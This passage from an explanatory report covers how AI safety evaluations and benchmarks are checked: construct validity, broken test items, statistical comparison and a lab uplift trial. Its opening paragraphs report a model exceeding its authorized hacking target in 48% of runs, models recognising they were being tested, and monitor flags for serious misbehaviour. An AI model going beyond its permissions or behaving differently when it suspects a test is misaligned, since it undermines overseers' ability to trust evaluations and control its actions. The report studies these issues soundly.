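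OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports an even cleaner result on a test with very hard or impossible hacking tasks. GPT-5.6 Sol went beyond its authorized target 48% of the time, and Astra never did. *OpenAI's Astra alignment claims are dubious*, a critique on the forum LessWrong, argues that the test was probably easy to recognize, because Astra reasoned about grading in at least half the runs. But OpenAI says this reasoning was largely about whether the task was deliberately impossible, which is different from realizing that the second target was a trap. The result is some evidence of improvement, but it doesn't show that Astra would never exceed its permissions in real use.

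More realistic tests should reduce the problem. OpenAI took 54,218 tasks that its employees had given to coding agents, kept each conversation up to the final turn, and had Astra and GPT-5.6 Sol continue from there. Another language model simulated the files and tools. When a judge model compared Astra's continuations with the originals, it mistook Astra's for the real one 42.6% of the time, compared with the 50% expected from guessing. Astra's reasoning showed awareness of being tested in 9.6% of these tasks, compared with 2.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol.

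A monitor flagged 34 of Astra's continuations for serious misbehaviour and 73 of GPT-5.6 Sol's. When OpenAI left out every task on which either model had mentioned being tested, Astra still had about 57% fewer serious flags than Sol. The difference is therefore less likely to be due to the models recognizing the test, but the check can't exclude cases where a model recognized it without saying so.

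## How can an evaluation suite itself be checked?

A suite can give misleading results even if no developer trains for it and no model recognizes it. Its items may measure something other than what they are named for, its answer key may contain mistakes, or its scores may change between runs. Once an evaluator has confirmed that the suite covers the intended risks, five further checks can find these problems. The quickest takes an afternoon of reading, and the longest is a laboratory trial that lasts for months.

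### What each test claims to measure

An evaluator can begin by reading each benchmark's documentation and writing down the ability the benchmark is meant to measure, the task it uses, its scoring method and the claim its creators make from the scores. A weak connection between any of these weakens the claim.

Bean and colleagues applied this scheme in their review of 445 benchmarks. They began with 46,114 papers from six leading conferences, and a keyword search reduced these to 2,189. A language model screened out most of the irrelevant papers, leaving 522. Twenty-nine experts then selected the final 445 and answered a fixed set of questions about each one.

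| Practice | Share of benchmarks |
|---|---|
| Defines what it measures | 78.2% |
| Presents evidence that it measures this | 53.4% |
| Compares results with other benchmarks of similar abilities | 35.2% |
| Compares results with a human baseline | 32.4% |
| Compares results with a more realistic setting | 31.2% |
| Draws at least some items at random from a defined set | 17.1% |
| Uses a complete real-world task | Less than 10% |

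The 53.4% is the share of benchmarks whose creators offered some evidence of validity, not the share that are valid. In some cases the evidence was only an argument that the design better captured what users want. The percentages are approximate because the experts had to use judgement. When two of them reviewed the same paper, their agreement averaged 0.52 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. The review covers conference papers up to 2024, so it leaves out most of the tests that developers build for their own release decisions.

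Bean and colleagues turned their findings into eight recommendations, and used GSM8K, the benchmark of grade-school mathematics problems, to illustrate them.

| Recommendation | How GSM8K does |
|---|---|
| Define the ability | Gives a clear definition, but doesn't separate reading comprehension from reasoning |
| Measure only that ability | Calculation errors can lower the score, and the benchmark has no built-in calculator |
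| Choose representative items | Has varied questions, but no reworded versions to test sensitivity to phrasing |
| Acknowledge the limits of reused material | Avoids the problem by using new questions |
| Prepare for contamination | Has no held-out questions, and models do worse on new questions of the same kind |
| Use statistics to compare models | Reports several runs with standard deviations |
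| Analyse errors | Has no error analysis |
| Justify the benchmark's validity | Explains how it differs from older sets, but not how school mathematics relates to logical reasoning in general |

They still consider GSM8K generally valid for grade-school mathematics. Broader claims, such as that a high score shows logical reasoning, are weaker.

An evaluator can test for some unwanted influences directly. For example, 21.1% of the benchmarks require a structured answer format, such as JSON. Suppose a model gets 80% of medical questions right when it answers freely but only 60% when it must use JSON. The 20-point gap reflects formatting, so the evaluator shouldn't report it as ignorance of medicine.

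### Faulty items and graders

Even a well-documented suite can contain bad items. To find them, reviewers need to read the instructions, work through the reference answer, and check whether the grader accepts correct responses and rejects wrong ones. If the grader is a model, they also need to measure its error rates.

Even a careful review can miss many faults. SWE-bench Verified contains 500 programming problems, chosen from 1,699 after three experts had checked each one. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes a later audit of 138 of those 500. At least six engineers reviewed each problem, and another team checked every fault the engineers reported. The reviewers found serious faults in 82 of the 138 problems (59.4%).

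In 49 of the 82 problems, the automated tests required details of the solution that the description didn't mention. One test required a function with a particular name, so a programmer who fixed the bug but chose another name would fail. In another 26, the tests checked for extra features. One of these problems had tests for three bugs but a description of only one. The other seven problems had miscellaneous faults.

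The 59.4% figure doesn't describe the whole benchmark because OpenAI audited only the 138 problems that its model o3 had failed to solve consistently in 64 runs. This is an efficient way to find tests that reject correct solutions, since such tests make even a good model fail. But faults should be much rarer among the other 362 problems. The audit shows that at least 82 of the 500 problems, or 16%, were faulty. It provides little evidence about tests that accept wrong solutions, because they make a problem look easy.

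OpenAI advised developers to switch to a newer benchmark, SWE-Bench Pro, and then audited that too. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* reports that an automated filter flagged 286 of the 731 public tasks. AI agents investigated the flagged tasks, and a researcher who reviewed their findings judged 200 to be broken (27% of all 731 tasks). A separate review, in which five engineers examined each flagged task, identified 249 as broken (34% of all tasks). OpenAI therefore estimated that about 30% of the tasks were broken and withdrew its recommendation.

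A model can still pass a broken task. The best reported score on SWE-Bench Pro was 80.3%, so if 30% of the tasks are broken, the top-scoring model must have passed at least a third of the broken ones. Some broken tasks have tests too weak to catch an incomplete solution. The engineers considered this the main fault in 9.4% of all tasks, while the agents did so in 4.1%.

The SWE-Bench Pro audit would have been stronger if the engineers had also reviewed a random sample of the 445 unflagged tasks, without knowing which tasks the filter had flagged. If they had found three broken tasks in a sample of 60, for example, that would suggest about 22 among the 445 and raise their estimate of the share of broken tasks from 34% to 37%. *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse*, a post on LessWrong, describes a separate audit of the whole set that found 15% to 24% of tasks unsolvable. This is roughly consistent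 with OpenAI's results, where about 25% of tasks still count as broken if we exclude those where the engineers considered weak tests the main fault.

Epoch AI corrected its own mathematics benchmark, FrontierMath. In May 2026 it announced in *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems, and that people would check them. The corrected version appeared in June and, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)* (2026), addresses errors in 42% of problems. This is a share of the whole benchmark, unlike the 59.4% for SWE-bench Verified. According to systems-analysis.ru, Epoch corrected 135 of the original 350 problems and removed 12.

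Backlist's *FrontierMath v2 audit fixed errors in 42% of problems* reports that the corrections raised scores but left the rankings broadly similar. We would expect this if the errors affected all models alike. Suppose the answer key is wrong for 20% of problems, so correct answers to those problems earn nothing. A model that can solve 90% of the problems will score 72%, and one that can solve 60% will score 48%. The order is right, but both scores are too low. Such errors matter most when a decision depends on a fixed threshold, because a model whose true ability is above a danger level could score below it.

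Evaluators can use earlier results to decide which items to review first. For each item, they calculate the correlation between passing it and the score on all the other items. If strong systems tend to fail an item that weak ones pass, the answer key may be wrong. On a safety test, though, a stronger model may really behave worse, so reviewers should read the item before removing it.

In *BenchBench*, Zheng, Luo and colleagues (2026) had language models write thousands of test questions. Models that wrote more invalid questions also tended to write questions that were worse at separating strong systems from weak ones, with a correlation of −0.62. But that correlation is based on only six question-writing models. Without GPT-5 mini, which did best on both measures, it would be about −0.15, so it is weak evidence of a general pattern.

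### Repeated runs and fair comparisons

Even when the questions are sound, a difference between two scores may be due to chance. The simple standard error for one score assumes that the questions are independent. To compare two systems on the same test, an evaluator should pair their results question by question and account for groups of related questions.

Suppose systems A and B answer 400 questions, four about each of 100 documents. A gets 280 right and B gets 260, so A leads by 5 percentage points. They have different results on 52 questions, of which A alone gets 36 right and B alone gets 16 right. The 52 questions come from only 20 of the documents:

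| Number of documents | A's lead on each document |
|---|---|
| 8 | 3 questions |
| 6 | 2 questions |
| 80 | 0 |
| 2 | −2 questions |
| 4 | −3 questions |

When every document has the same number of questions, the standard error of A's overall lead is

$$SE = \frac{1}{n}\sqrt{\sum_c (D_c - \bar D)^2}$$

where $n$ is the number of questions, $D_c$ is A's lead on document $c$, and $\bar D$ is its average lead per document, here 0.2 questions. The sum is 136, so the standard error is $\sqrt{136}/400$, or 2.9 percentage points. This is a clustered standard error, because it treats each document's questions as a cluster. Other calculations give different answers:

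| Calculation | Standard error | 95% confidence interval for A's lead |
|---|---|---|
| Treats the scores as unrelated and the questions as independent | 3.3 points | −1.5 to 11.5 points |
| Pairs the results by question | 1.8 points | 1.5 to 8.5 points |
| Pairs the results and groups them by document | 2.9 points | −0.7 to 10.7 points |

Pairing narrows the interval because many questions are easy or hard for both systems, and comparing results on the same question removes that shared difficulty. Grouping by document widens it because A's advantage comes from a few documents. An evaluator who paired the results but did not group them would wrongly conclude that A's lead was statistically significant.

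An evaluator who runs the whole test several times should average each question's results across the runs before calculating $D_c$.

Rerunning an evaluation with a different set-up can largely reverse its ranking of models. *How to Evaluate When You Don't Know How to Evaluate?* (Qian, Samuel and colleagues, 2026) compared six small Norwegian language models that differed only in their training data. In one set-up, the models saw each question without the answer options, and the score was the share of questions for which they gave the right answer a higher probability than the other options. In another, they saw lettered options, and the score was based on the probability they gave to the right letter. The set-ups also combined and adjusted scores differently. The two rankings had a Kendall's $\tau$ of −0.6, so 12 of the 15 pairs of models changed order. A developer using these rankings to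 choose training data could therefore have made opposite decisions depending on the set-up.

The researchers, at the University of Oslo, looked for better set-ups by testing 26 small models in four languages at several points during training. They judged each set-up by three criteria:

- **Monotonicity:** Scores should rise as a model receives more training. The researchers measured this with the rank correlation between the amount of training and the score.
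- **Non-randomness:** The best model should score well above chance, relative to the noise in the scores. If it scores 40%, chance is 25%, and scores typically vary by 3 points late in training, the value is 5.
- **Ranking consistency:** The order of the models should change little from one point in training to the next. The researchers measured this with Kendall's $\tau$.

For the small models, scoring the probability of the right answer beat other scoring methods in 93% of comparisons, while accuracy won 6%. Accuracy doesn't reflect a gradual rise in the right answer's probability until that answer becomes the model's top choice. For three larger models, the figures were 63% and 37%. Giving models five solved examples and using several versions of the prompt helped at both sizes.

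These criteria identify set-ups that give a clear and stable signal, but a set-up can meet all three while measuring the wrong thing. Qian and colleagues acknowledge that a high-scoring set-up might measure only a narrow ability. Monotonicity would also be a poor criterion for many safety tests, because training can make a model less safe. An evaluator who preferred tests whose scores always improved could discard a test that detected this decline.

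### Which tests agree with each other

If two benchmarks both measure mathematical ability, models that do well on one should usually do well on the other (convergent validity). Their scores should also correlate more strongly with each other than with scores on a history test (discriminant validity). If they don't, the "mathematics" scores may only reflect general ability, as with the psychology exam that stood in for unrelated MMLU subjects.

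Model size makes this harder to check, because larger models tend to do better at almost everything. Suppose every test's scores have a correlation of 0.85 with the logarithm of model size. An evaluator can estimate how closely two tests agree among models of the same size with the partial correlation:

$$r_{12\cdot s} = \frac{r_{12} - r_{1s}r_{2s}}{\sqrt{(1-r_{1s}^2)(1-r_{2s}^2)}}$$

where $r_{12}$ is the correlation between the tests, and $r_{1s}$ and $r_{2s}$ are their correlations with size.

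| Pair of tests | Correlation | Correlation after allowing for size |
|---|---|---|
| Two mathematics tests | 0.90 | 0.64 |
| A mathematics test and a history test | 0.80 | 0.28 |

The adjusted correlations are good evidence that the mathematics tests share something that the history test doesn't, even though the raw correlations look similar. If the two mathematics tests had a raw correlation of only 0.80, their adjusted correlation would also be 0.28, and there would be no evidence of a separate mathematical ability.

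Kearns (2026), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, builds this idea into a model of many tests at once. It starts from the latent factor model that psychologists use to study human abilities:

$$x = Lf + e$$

Here $x$ is a list of one AI system's benchmark scores, and $f$ is a shorter list of its underlying abilities. The loadings in the table $L$ show how strongly each score depends on each ability, and $e$ contains errors specific to each benchmark, such as those caused by confusing instructions. If the benchmarks are valid, the two mathematics tests should have high loadings on the same ability, and the history test should have a lower loading on it.

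Earlier researchers who fitted such models to AI results found one dominant factor. In a study of 591 models by Ilić and Gignac, it accounted for 65.6% of the variation in scores. Kearns suspects that factors like this largely stand for model size, and therefore adds size as an influence on every ability:

$$f = w\log(\text{size}) + \varepsilon$$

where $w$ describes how much each ability depends on size, and $\varepsilon$ is the part that size doesn't explain. Kearns calls the result the structured capabilities model.

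The model also needs to allow for guessing, and for the fact that scores can't exceed 100%. Kearns does this by converting each score, apart from adjustable constants, to

$$\log\frac{x-c}{1-x}$$

where $c$ is the score expected from guessing. On a four-option test, a rise from 85% to 95% adds 1.25 on this scale, while a rise from 70% to 85% adds only 0.98. The last few points therefore count for more, as they should if they are harder to gain.

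Kearns fitted the model to results from 4,395 openly available AI models on 19 tasks from BIG-Bench Hard, a reasoning benchmark. It fitted better than an ordinary latent factor model on measures that penalize complexity, and the dominant factor that seemed to represent model size disappeared. It also predicted scores on tasks left out of the fitting better than an existing method that attributes all variation in scores to ability and none to error.

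The evidence that the general factor is mostly model size is weaker than these results suggest. In Ilić and Gignac's study, size explained only 25% of the variation in their general factor. Kearns's 4,395 models also include many that are probably close relatives, whereas Ilić and Gignac removed redundant ones. All 19 tasks come from one multiple-choice benchmark, so we can't tell from them whether mathematics tests from different sources agree. Developers often keep the sizes of their commercial models secret, so the method is hard to apply to those models.

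An evaluator can check a suite by writing down which tests should agree, and which shouldn't, before looking at the scores. Suppose a suite's honesty test agrees with a trivia test as closely as with another honesty test. A model may then be scoring higher on honesty because it knows more facts, and its developer shouldn't report the higher scores as an improvement in honesty.

### Whether scores predict real outcomes

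Tests can agree with one another and still fail to predict what happens outside them. Checking whether they predict it requires an outcome that matters in its own right. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) used success in a real laboratory as that outcome. The study is a randomized trial similar to the one described earlier with Righetti's call for more realistic tests, and Righetti is one of its senior authors.

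In the summer of 2025, 153 people with little laboratory experience worked alone on biology tasks for up to 39 four-hour sessions. The researchers randomly gave 77 of them access to the internet and the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with safety classifiers turned off. The other 76 had only the internet. The main outcome was whether participants completed three core tasks that together represent the work needed to make a virus: growing cells, assembling DNA and producing a harmless virus. The staff who assessed the results didn't know who had used AI.

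| Outcome | With AI | Without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Completed all three core tasks | 4 of 77 (5.2%) | 5 of 76 (6.6%) |
| Grew cells successfully | 68.8% | 55.3% |

The success rate for all three tasks was 0.79 times as high with AI as without it, but the 95% confidence interval runs from 0.24 to 2.62. The data are compatible with AI cutting the success rate to a quarter or more than doubling it, so they don't show that AI made no difference. They are fairly strong evidence against a very large effect, such as a fivefold increase, for these people using these models.

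Hong and colleagues had expected success rates of 40.4% with AI and 18.8% without it, a ratio of about 2.1. That ratio is inside the trial's confidence interval for the ratio, so the trial didn't exclude the relative effect it was designed to detect. But the tasks were much harder than expected. The confidence interval for the AI group's success rate runs from about 2% to 13%, far below 40%. At success rates this low, a new trial would need roughly 320 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a doubling from 6.6%.

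Other results suggest that AI helped somewhat. Participants with AI successfully grew cells about six days sooner, and a larger share of them reached 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked. A later analysis that combined all the tasks estimated that AI multiplied the chance of success on a typical task by 1.42, with a 95% range from 0.74 to 2.62. The researchers chose this analysis after seeing how few people had finished, so it is weaker evidence than a planned one.

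Benchmark scores from the same period looked more alarming. The researchers chose the models partly for their performance on biology benchmarks, and cite work in which leading models outperformed experts. OpenAI's o3, which participants could use, had matched or substantially beaten human experts on most of the company's biology tests. Anyone using those scores to predict how much AI would help a novice would probably have expected a clearer advantage.

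The difference has several possible causes. Experts write benchmark questions in technical language, but a novice may not know what to ask or how to recognize a wrong answer. The models often gave incorrect DNA sequences and materials for the assembly task, and participants with AI requested the correct materials at about the same rate as those without it. Some of the necessary skills may be easier to learn by watching someone, since both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model. Participants may also have used the models badly. They had only four hours of training, and 40% of the AI group never uploaded an image for a model to examine.

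The trial shows that a high benchmark score doesn't guarantee a large benefit for novices, but it can't show how well benchmark scores predict that benefit. To find out, researchers would need to run trials of several models with different scores and see whether the higher-scoring ones helped people more. The models in this trial are also more than a year old, and Hong and colleagues warn against using the results to estimate the worst-case risk from leading models.

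Evaluators can collect such evidence much more easily for less dangerous uses. A company that has used five models for customer service could compare their benchmark scores with the share of requests each one resolved. Five models are too few to estimate the correlation precisely, but if the highest-scoring model resolved the fewest requests, the company would have a good reason to stop choosing models by that benchmark.
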